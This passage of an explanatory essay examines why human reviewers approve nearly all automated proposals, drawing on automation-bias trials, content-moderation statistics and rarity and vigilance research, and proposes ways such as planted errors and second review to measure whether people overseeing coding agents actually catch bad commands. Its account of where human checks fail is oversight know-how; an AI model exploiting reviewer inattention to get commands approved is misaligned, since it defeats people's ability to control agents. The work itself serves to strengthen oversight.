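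Real systems may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and a radiologist who uses one for months learns where it fails. Radiologists have more reason to be suspicious when errors are frequent, and less after ten perfect suggestions in a row.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't always stop people from accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

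Physicians given sound recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in half the cases. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

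A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to reduce the damage. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light for each case, which combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. The warnings may have made them think harder, or they may simply have relied on the other models' ratings to locate the errors. If they relied on the ratings, a hospital could hold back doubtful recommendations automatically, without needing physicians to notice the light.

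Clinicians catch far more errors when finding them is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues inserted common errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and left–right confusions, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The reports were not AI drafts, and many of the errors were visible in the text alone. A fluent, consistent draft that is wrong about the patient would be harder to catch.

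### Errors that nobody planted

Errors that researchers plant can be more or less obvious than the ones a system makes itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using a system's own mistakes. Their program, CORA, answers dermatology questions with a language model and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their original answer.

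Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48. The physicians did not accept every answer CORA gave, and they did better than the radiologists with the mammograms. Answering first may have helped, since it gave them an opinion to defend, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

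Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 where they saw no support. They had reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others.

The numbers are small, and causation could partly run in the other direction. Physicians rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources higher.

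Physicians in ordinary practice may also rely on AI less than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of PreA, a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting what PreA produced. That is reasonable if PreA's assessments differed noticeably from what the physicians would have written anyway, but if the two were much the same, wholesale copying would have been just as hard to detect.

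### Whose proposal, and which answer is easier

A doctor can override a drug interaction alert and keep the original order with a click or two, while following the alert means finding another drug. A doctor who has stopped reading what the software proposes will therefore reject almost every alert. When a language model suggests a diagnosis, agreeing is easier than working out an alternative, so the same doctor will accept almost every suggestion. Someone comparing the two rejection rates might wrongly conclude that the doctor distrusts fixed rules and trusts language models.

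However, doctors don't always choose the option that takes the least effort. At both Sanford and Hokkaido, they were willing to do extra work when they had a reason to keep their own order. The Sanford alert removes the painkiller unless the doctor puts it back. Doctors let the removal stand for 96% of patients who were new to these drugs, but restored the order for most of those who had taken one recently. At Hokkaido, doctors contacted a pharmacist for a password to keep their order.

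Drafted replies are harder to explain. Sending a draft unchanged is the quickest way to answer, yet clinicians almost never did it, while radiologists accepted wrong ratings most of the time. The difference may be partly due to how much work checking takes. A clinician has to read the patient's message anyway, often knows the answer by the end of it, and can quickly see when a draft has missed the point. A radiologist has to interpret the whole mammogram to check a suggested rating, which is the work the suggestion was supposed to save.

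## Content-moderation queues

When software flags a post for a moderator, it is in effect proposing to remove it. Moderators reject almost none of these proposals on some services and more than half on others. Much of the difference comes from what the software is built to detect and how high a confidence score a post needs before it is flagged.

### From upload to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes how large services usually handle a post. Suppose someone uploads a video of a street fight. The service first compares the file with databases of material already known to break its rules, and blocks it if it matches. This video is new, so it goes live within seconds. A classifier then estimates how likely it is to break the rules, and viewers can report it.

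If the classifier's confidence is high enough, the service may delete the video immediately. Otherwise the video goes into a queue for a human moderator. It often stays online in the meantime, perhaps shown to fewer people. The moderator approves the software's proposal by removing the video, or rejects it by leaving the video up. After a removal, the uploader can usually appeal, and a moderator looks at the video again.

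Many posts never reach a moderator. In late 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of Pinterest's spam removals but only 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour. A moderator might not see an automatically removed post unless its author appeals. Moderators also don't see posts that neither software nor users flag, except on the few services that screen everything, such as Lego Life, a children's app where moderators check every post before publication.

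Automatic removal takes the easy cases out of the queue, which can raise the moderators' rejection rate. Sandboxing can have a similar effect on the rejection rate for coding agents.

The order of the queue can also affect the rejection rate. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives priority to posts that are likely to break the rules, are spreading quickly or could do serious harm. If moderators never reach the bottom of such a queue, the flags they review are probably right more often than the ones they don't. A company short of moderators could therefore have a lower rejection rate.

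The default outcome also depends on whether a flagged post stays online while it awaits review. A moderator who never reviews the post effectively rejects the flag if the post is still online, and approves it if the service has hidden the post.

### Known files and new material

A temporary EU regulation from 2021 allowed messaging and email services to scan for child sexual abuse and required them to report how often their tools were wrong. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) includes figures from Google and the social app Yubo on how often human reviewers didn't confirm a flag.

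| Company | What the tools look for | Not confirmed, 2023 | Not confirmed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Copies of known abuse material | 18 of 1,576 (1.1%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.5%) |
| Yubo | New abuse material and grooming | 20% | 13% |

Grooming means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. Yubo's percentages are the shares of flagged cases in which moderators took no action.

Google's figures cover *hash matching*. A hash is a digital fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Some types match only exact copies, while others also match images that have been cropped or resized. The databases hold hashes of files that somebody has already identified as abuse material, so Google's reviewers are mostly giving a second opinion on a picture that another person has judged, and frequent disagreement would be surprising.

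False matches are very rare. According to tests cited by the European Commission, the most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, makes at most one in 50 billion. If that means 50 billion scanned files, Microsoft would get about one false match every five years at its 2024 scanning rate. Google uses several tools, so this doesn't establish why its 18 items were unconfirmed, but accidental matches probably weren't the main cause. It seems more likely that some files should never have been in the database, or that reviewers disagreed with the original judgement, for example about a person's age.

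The true share of bad matches could be higher than 1.1%. In the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), Google and three other companies said their analysts audited samples of the matches. If Google's reviewers still checked only a sample in 2023, the 1.1% figure, which divides by all 1,576 flagged items, counts every unchecked match as correct.

A reviewer who confirmed every match without looking at it would have a rejection rate of 0%, about one percentage point below Google's. The figures show that somebody looked at some of the items, but they are very weak evidence of how carefully the reviewers worked.

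No one has judged new material before, so a classifier has to predict from patterns in its training data whether an image shows abuse. Grooming is harder still to detect, because the evidence is spread over a conversation and many of the messages could be innocent. The tools score each conversation on several characteristics and combine the scores into a probability. The company chooses how high the probability has to be before the tool flags the conversation for a moderator.

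That choice can change the rejection rate a great deal. Take an invented service with 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which involve grooming, and moderators who never make a mistake:

| Threshold | Grooming flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags rejected | Grooming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 1,000 | 56% | 200 |
| High | 500 | 100 | 17% | 500 |

The high threshold gives a much better-looking rejection rate and misses 300 more cases of grooming.

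A stricter threshold could explain Yubo's fall from 20% to 13%. It would also produce the kind of drop seen between 2023, when Yubo suspended 6,780 accounts for soliciting or exploiting children, and 2024, when it identified 3,742 cases of solicitation. A better tool combined with fewer offenders would produce much the same figures, and so might moderators' growing trust in the tool. Yubo's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

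LinkedIn also reported that its reviewers confirmed 31 of 75 suspected files in the second half of 2021 and rejected the other 44 (59%). Only six of the 31 confirmed files were already known. If reviewers nearly always confirm known files, almost all of the rejected ones must have been new to the databases.

### Two versions of the same tool

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has published better evidence about how moderators respond to software. Punyon and Montrose (2020) built a classifier there to flag condescending or dismissive comments, and they describe it in *The Unfriendly Robot*. Moderators either accepted a flag, which removed the comment, or declined it. They also handled flags from users in the same period, so the two kinds of flag can be compared.

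| Version of the classifier | Classifier's flags accepted | Users' flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First, July to September 2019 | 6,833 of 15,564 (43.9%) | 2,942 of 4,870 (60.4%) |
| Second, from September 2019 | 25,695 of 35,341 (72.7%) | 7,523 of 11,810 (63.7%) |

After the classifier was retrained, the moderators rejected 27% of its flags, down from 56%. Their acceptance of users' flags rose by only about three percentage points, which suggests that they hadn't simply become more willing to accept flags. A stricter threshold can't explain much of the change either, because the classifier flagged 0.9% of all comments before retraining and 0.8% after it. Most of the improvement probably came from better flags, and the moderators must have been reading the flags to respond to the difference.

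An accepted flag wasn't always correct, because moderators sometimes removed a flagged comment for a reason other than unfriendliness. The classifier was also trained on flags that users raised and moderators handled, so its acceptance rate partly measures how well it imitates those users and moderators.

Two other programs on the same network illustrate how much the rejection rate depends on design. Natty, built by volunteers, looks for posts in the answer section that don't answer the question, and flags them automatically only when its confidence is high. Stack Overflow (2019) reported that almost 17,000 of these automatic flags were marked helpful and five were declined, a rejection rate of about 0.03%.

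SmokeDetector scans every new or edited post for spam and sends suspicious ones to a chat room, where people check them before flagging anything. According to Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange?* (2020), the volunteers who run it accept many false alarms because a person looks at each post. If they tuned SmokeDetector until people rejected its suggestions as rarely as they reject Natty's flags, it would probably miss a lot of spam.

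### What appeals measure

Some companies report how often they reverse a removal after an appeal. Meta's figures for child sexual abuse material on its services in the EU show how much the reversal rate depends on the denominator. The 2022 figures come from the European Commission's first report and the others from its second.

| Year | Items acted on | Items appealed | Items restored | Restored, of all items acted on | Restored, of appealed items |
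|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.6 million | 29,000 | 3,700 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| 2023 | 3.6 million | 254,500 | 11,600 | 0.32% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 1.5 million | 76,900 | 1,800 | 0.12% | 2.3% |

2022 was the best of Meta's three years when restored items are measured as a share of everything it acted on, but the worst when they are measured as a share of appeals. Users appealed only 0.4% of the items in 2022 and 7% in 2023, and an item that nobody appeals is unlikely to be restored, even if it broke no rules. The share of all items therefore treats every mistake that users didn't appeal as a correct decision. The share of appeals covers only users who complained, and they may well have had better grounds than those who didn't.

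Both percentages measure how often removals are reversed on appeal, not how often moderators reject flags. When a moderator rejects a flag, the post stays up and its author has nothing to appeal. Appeals can therefore catch only mistaken removals, whether a moderator approved them or no person reviewed them. For example, moderators might reject 2,000 of 10,000 flags and remove the other 8,000 posts. If 400 authors appeal and 20 win, the moderators' rejection rate is 20%, but the reversals are 5% of appeals and 0.25% of removals.

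The rate at which reviewers reject flags and the rate at which appeals succeed can move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of flags that Google's reviewers didn't confirm fell from 1.1% to 0.5%, while the share of appeals against account suspensions that succeeded rose from 3.4% (10 of 297) to 8.8% (19 of 216).

The European Commission had to put two kinds of figure in one table of error rates because the companies had calculated them differently, and it warns readers about this. The table lists LinkedIn's error rate for 2023 as 0%, based on no appeals.

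### Posts that nobody flags

A moderation system can have a low rejection rate and still miss most of what a service wants to remove. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on the social network Bluesky by judging posts themselves under its published policy. They judged unsafe 83.7% of a sample of posts Bluesky had labelled as unsafe, and 34.6% of 1,000 unlabelled posts chosen for their similarity to labelled ones. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 2.7% unsafe, while Bluesky had labelled 0.6%.

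Human moderators assign three of the nine labels in the sample, so the 16.3% disagreement on labelled posts isn't a rejection rate for Bluesky's software. Majumdar and colleagues also took equal numbers of posts for each label, so rare labels affect the figure more than they would in ordinary use. The random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, too few to estimate precisely how many the platform misses.

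The gap on Stack Overflow was wider. For years, moderators had accepted about three-quarters of users' flags for offensive comments, and had removed 0.105% of all comments as a result. Punyon and Montrose then asked moderators and other users to classify randomly chosen comments. The median person called 3.5% of them unfriendly, 33 times the share that moderators had removed. People told to look for unfriendliness will find more of it, so the true gap was probably smaller. Still, once the second classifier was in use, moderators removed 0.78% of comments, more than seven times the old share. The rate at which they had accepted users' flags did not show how many unfriendly comments nobody had flagged.

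### Audits in volunteer queues

Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, relies on volunteers to review suggested edits, new answers and requests to close questions. Some reviewers approved everything regardless of quality, so Stack Exchange mixes *audits*, review tasks with a known answer, into the queues on several of its larger sites.

Most audits use real posts, either bad ones that the site has already deleted or good ones that users have voted up, so a volunteer who approves everything or rejects everything will fail. The display hides the vote count because it would reveal the answer. For suggested edits, a program inserts random words into a post, and the reviewer is supposed to reject the result. Reviewers find out immediately whether they passed. Repeated failures lead to a two-day suspension, and the length doubles each time the reviewer is suspended again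 within a month.

Only moderators and staff can see the full audit results. Chris S, a moderator on the Stack Exchange site Server Fault, reported that most audits had high pass rates but that reviewers failed more than half in some areas. Chris S thought many of the posts in those failed audits could reasonably have been judged either way, which would make the failure rate a poor measure of inattention.

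Ambiguous audits are hard to avoid when a program picks them from past votes and deletions. A popular question may break the rules, and a careful reviewer who says so will fail the audit. One user failed an audit for clicking "close" just to see how many others had found fault with the question. A reviewer can also pass every audit and still skim the real edits. One Server Fault user learned to recognise the edit audits because they loaded slowly and had nonsense in the title, and rejected them almost mechanically.

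It is also unclear how much the audits improve reviewing. One experienced user recalled people who approved everything, got suspended and came back as good reviewers. Many may have improved this way, but suspensions also keep out people who keep failing audits, so average review quality would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

Most of the proposals in these queues come from people. The audits can show whether a volunteer is paying attention to a stranger's edit, but the same volunteer might be more trusting, or more suspicious, of an edit by an AI system.

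### How little platforms publish

Five companies reported to the European Commission for 2023 and 2024, and only Google and Yubo gave a rate based on human review of flags. Meta and LinkedIn used appeals, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. None of the five separated the errors by tool, although the regulation required this.

Stack Overflow also discloses less than it used to. Its newer spam filter compares each post with recently removed spam and can block it before anyone reads it. Stack Overflow (2026) describes the filter's false-positive rate as incredibly low but gives no figure, whereas Punyon and Montrose had reported theirs with exact flag counts.

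Reddit's volunteer moderators work from a queue that combines users' reports with posts caught by spam filters and by AutoModerator, a program that applies each community's own rules. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators, most of whom said they regularly leave the queue to check the surrounding conversation or the user's history. This suggests that many of them investigate, though the survey didn't measure how often they overrule a filter.

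Some Reddit communities make their moderation logs public. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, collected 36,514 log entries from 340 of these communities, covering three months of 2019. The entries include 8,912 approvals and 14,878 removals, and bots made 6,792 of the removals. On Reddit, "approve" means that a post stays up, so approving a post that a filter has caught rejects the filter's proposal.

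If people made all the approvals, they kept 52% of the posts and comments they either approved or removed. The published counts don't show whether a filter, a user or nobody had flagged an item, so this figure can't be used as the rate at which moderators reject the decisions of Reddit's filters. Moderators who agree with an automatic removal can also leave it in place, so the log may record their disagreements but omit much of their agreement. To calculate the rejection rate, researchers would need a log of what flagged each item and which automatic removals moderators reviewed and left in place.

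## Telling good proposals from inattentive reviewers

A reviewer could approve nearly everything for any of five reasons. The proposals may nearly all be good, or a filter such as a sandbox may have removed most of the bad ones before the reviewer saw them. The reviewer may not look at the proposals, or may be unable to judge them. Or the reviewer may spot a bad proposal and approve it anyway because refusing is too much trouble.

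### Five ways to approve 97%

In each row of this invented example, the reviewer refuses 30 of 1,000 proposals.

| Explanation | Bad proposals | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all proposals are good | 10 | 9 | 21 | 90% |
| A filter removed most bad proposals | 10 | 9 | 21 | 90% |
| The reviewer doesn't look | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% |
| The reviewer looks but can't judge | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% |
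| Refusing costs too much | 100 | 28 | 2 | 28% |

The approval rate is 97% in every row, and even someone who knew which proposals were bad couldn't fully tell the explanations apart. A reviewer who doesn't look and one who can't judge produce identical rows, although fewer prompts might help the first and only better information would help the second. The rows for good proposals and for a filter are also identical, and would differ only if someone switched the filter off.

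Several explanations for a low rejection rate can be true at once, and one can cause another. When nearly every proposal is good, people have less reason to check them carefully, and psychologists have found that they miss more of the bad ones.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People searched pictures that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

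Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the result with people looking for tools among toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten people missed 10% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Another ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already answered. But the rise from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that groups of ten were too small to confirm. A developer who presses Enter to approve a command and sees the problem a moment later may have made the same kind of slip, but the command may already have run.

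The effect has held up well since. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion in signal detection theory, shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, changed by only 0.13, which could be chance. A reviewer who has grown used to good proposals may therefore still be able to recognise a bad one, but want more proof before rejecting it.

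The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. The smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign that striking results were easier to publish. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and developers often get no such feedback on the commands they approve.

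Evidence from medical images is mixed. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that mammogram readers, who believed they were doing their ordinary work, missed cancers when 1% of the images contained one. Readers found the same cancers when half the images contained one. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

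The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter more than the rarity of errors in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a developer may see a slightly wrong command every day but a command that wipes the home directory only once in their career.

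There is much less evidence about AI proposals. Dangerous commands were very rare for Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who each encountered one in a whole session, but no comparison group encountered them often.

### Long sessions and repeated warnings

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then and describes the decline as ubiquitous. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

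Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some found that people got worse at recognising signals, and others found that people became more reluctant to report them. People may also stop looking for a while. Someone who has looked away makes neither correct reports nor false alarms, and Klein and Feltmate point out that the results would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes.

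The signals in these experiments were brief, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical images. Vigilance research therefore applies more directly to a developer who lets an agent run and watches for trouble than to one who answers prompts. The late-session drop in Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle whether people who answer prompts tire in the same way.

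Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, is probably more relevant to prompts. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings substantially less over time. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

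It's reasonable to read a familiar message faster, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread the same words. With a coding agent, this is risky because the wording around the command stays the same while the command itself changes. *Habituation at the Gate* found a pattern consistent with habituation among reviewers of agents' code, but it only observed the reviewers and didn't randomly assign them to see more or fewer proposals.

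### Teachers correcting wrong marks

People might also approve a bad proposal because they trust its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The 5 was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The survey randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

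| The 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label left teachers 0.30 points further from the fair mark, an increase of about 22%, when the mark was too harsh, but made no detectable difference when it was too lenient. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two when they analysed them together.

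Teachers' errors under either label were much larger than the label's effect. A teacher who kept the proposed 5 would have been off by 3 points. Teachers who could see which answers were right were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Some may have had a reason, such as giving credit for effort, but many probably started from the 5 and didn't move far enough, whoever had proposed it.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This is doubtful, because the teachers answered questions about competence after giving their marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The effect also looked larger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but these differences are too uncertain to rely on.

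### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show that not checking can be a sensible choice for a reviewer. A recruiter can give up some value, *C*, to check a candidate and be sure of the right answer, or accept the AI's recommendation and risk its being wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and *C* is 0.1, checking is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

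As the AI improves, fewer of its recommendations are doubtful enough to check, so some of its remaining errors get through. The recruiter is always right when the AI is useless, because they check everything, and when it is perfect, because they don't need to check. Accuracy is lower in between. The model exaggerates this drop by assuming that people who check never make mistakes, but the incentive to check less as the AI improves is real. If 1% of an agent's commands are bad, reading each one is worthwhile for the developer only if they value the effort it takes at less than a hundredth of what a right answer is worth to them. The company that owns the database may value a right answer much more highly.

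Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. Their answers were checked against test scores, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with an AI of one of three quality levels, and those with an AI knew roughly how often it was right. The table covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures for each AI are the averages without AI plus that AI's estimated effects.

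| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the worse of the two imperfect AIs spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, far more than chance would explain. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the rarity effect on AI advice, and people did look harder when errors were more common.

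It is less clear that looking harder helped. The advantage in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the advantage was 0.21 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua bases the claim that worse AI produced better decisions mainly on this score.

Recruiters with the 85% AI would also have done better by following every recommendation. They were wrong about 26% of the time and the AI only 15%, so at least 11 of those 26 percentage points must have come from overriding good advice. One wouldn't expect that of inattentive reviewers.

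Other experiments have found the same combination. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still responded too little to its predictions. Less effort usually means more agreement at a permission prompt, because yes is the default response, but not necessarily when people have to give their own answer.

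### Planted errors

A team can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in the proposals. If reviewers catch most of them, a high approval rate probably means that the proposals reaching them are good, whether or not a filter removed bad ones first. The team also has to count how often reviewers refuse good proposals, to rule out refusal at random.

The number of planted errors needed depends on the question. If the true catch rate is *C* and there are *n* planted errors, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*C*(1 − *C*)/*n*). For a catch rate of 14%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 50 planted errors and 1.1 points with 1,000.

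| Planted errors | Caught on average | About 95% of results would fall between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 3 and 12 (6% to 24%) |
| 200 | 28 | 18 and 38 (9% to 19%) |
| 1,000 | 140 | 119 and 161 (12% to 16%) |

With 50 planted errors, a team can't tell whether its reviewers' catch rate is nearer 6% or 24%, but it can usually tell that they aren't refusing at random. Someone who refuses 3% of proposals at random would catch five or more of the 50 errors less than 2% of the time, whereas a reviewer with a 14% catch rate would do so about 85% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% to 20% between two designs, a team needs a little over 600 planted errors for each.

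These figures assume the results are independent, as they would be if each error went to a different person. If 20 developers get 50 planted errors each, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 1,000 errors provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones.

Planting errors also changes how people review. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for the letter T on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained one. The researchers then added 50 screens. In one version most or all of these had a known target, and in another half did. With the added screens, the students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added screens contained it.

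This helps airports, many of which already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. But it makes it harder to measure how people review when nobody plants errors. If 1% of prompts are bad and a team adds 50 planted errors to 1,000 prompts, nearly 6% will be bad, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Adding one error for every 1,000 prompts would affect how people review less, but a developer would have to answer about 50,000 prompts to see 50 errors. It is easier to show many people one planted error each, as Anthropic did.

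The result of a planted-error test is invalid if reviewers can tell which errors were planted. One Stack Exchange volunteer learned to recognise audits because they loaded slowly. The result also applies only to the kind of error planted, since a reviewer who catches every deleted folder may know nothing about database settings.

A missed error doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. To find out, the team can ask the reviewer right after the approval what the command would have done. A reviewer who can't remember the command probably didn't look at it, and one who remembers it but thinks it was harmless couldn't recognize the danger. If many reviewers describe the danger correctly despite having approved the command, refusing may be too much trouble. The team can test this by giving half the reviewers an easier way to refuse.

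### Response times

Response times show whether reviewers had enough time to read a proposal. Half a second, for example, is too short to read a 60-word script. Most systems can record response times without changing the prompt, so this is the easiest of these tests to run.

Approval times are easy to misread. A developer may be right to approve a familiar test command quickly, and a slow approval may only mean that they stepped away. It is more useful to check whether the same person slows down for unusual or risky commands. If that person's times have a standard deviation of 8 seconds, detecting a difference of 2 seconds takes about 250 routine commands and 250 unusual or risky ones. Most people's times include a few very long pauses, so the comparison should use medians or logarithms.

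Longer reading doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave medical students explanations of an AI's advice in an experiment with 257 participants. The explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Some students must have taken in the explanations, since they changed their answers, but a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misled them.

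### A judgement recorded first

If reviewers write down their own answers before they see the proposal, researchers can tell which reviewers already had the right answer. A reviewer who had it and still accepted a wrong proposal either deferred to the proposal or didn't compare the two. A reviewer who had a wrong answer, or none, may have been unable to judge the proposal.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this design with 372 Danish primary care doctors, who diagnosed invented patients and chose their treatment before and after seeing a test result. The survey randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick test of the same accuracy. Any difference in how much the doctors changed their decisions would therefore be due to the label.

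With coding agents, asking for the developer's own answer first works best when the question is about what the developer wants. Before an agent deletes old branches, for example, the program could ask the developer which ones to delete and compare the answer with the agent's command. This works badly when many answers are acceptable, because a developer who would have written a different script doesn't necessarily have a good reason to reject the agent's.

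The method also changes behaviour, because writing an answer down makes people think about the problem. The results may therefore make reviewers who normally see the proposal first look more careful than they usually are. The method also needs many decisions, because only those where the AI was wrong and the reviewer's own answer was right can reveal deference. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers would get 70% of those cases right alone, finding 50 useful cases requires about 700 decisions.

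### An independent second review

A second reviewer can look for bad proposals among those already approved. Of the four tests, only this one estimates the base rate in real work, and it uses the system's own errors instead of invented ones. If a careful second reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad approvals is probably below 1%.

Estimating the catch rate this way is harder. Suppose the first reviewer approved 970 of 1,000 proposals. The second reviewer judges that 12 of the 30 refused proposals were bad, and finds 2 bad ones in a random sample of 200 approvals. At that rate, about 10 of the 970 approved proposals would be bad, so the first reviewer would have caught 12 of about 22 bad proposals, or 55%. But because the sample contained only two bad approvals, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 82%. Checking all 970 would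 remove the sampling error, but it would mean reviewing every proposal twice.

The second reviewer must not see the first one's decision, and needs more time or better information. Otherwise, the two reviewers may miss the same things. For example, if neither can tell what a hidden script does, they will agree that it is fine. To find out what a filter contributes, the second reviewer should also check a sample of the commands it blocked. If many of them were dangerous, that would explain why so few dangerous commands reached the first reviewer.

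A second review can also be a permanent safeguard, though an expensive one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners were no better at finding cancers when known cases were inserted into their workload than when two people screened the images. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the rarity effect, which isn't surprising if both readers have got used to finding nothing.

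## How much information approvals and rejections carry

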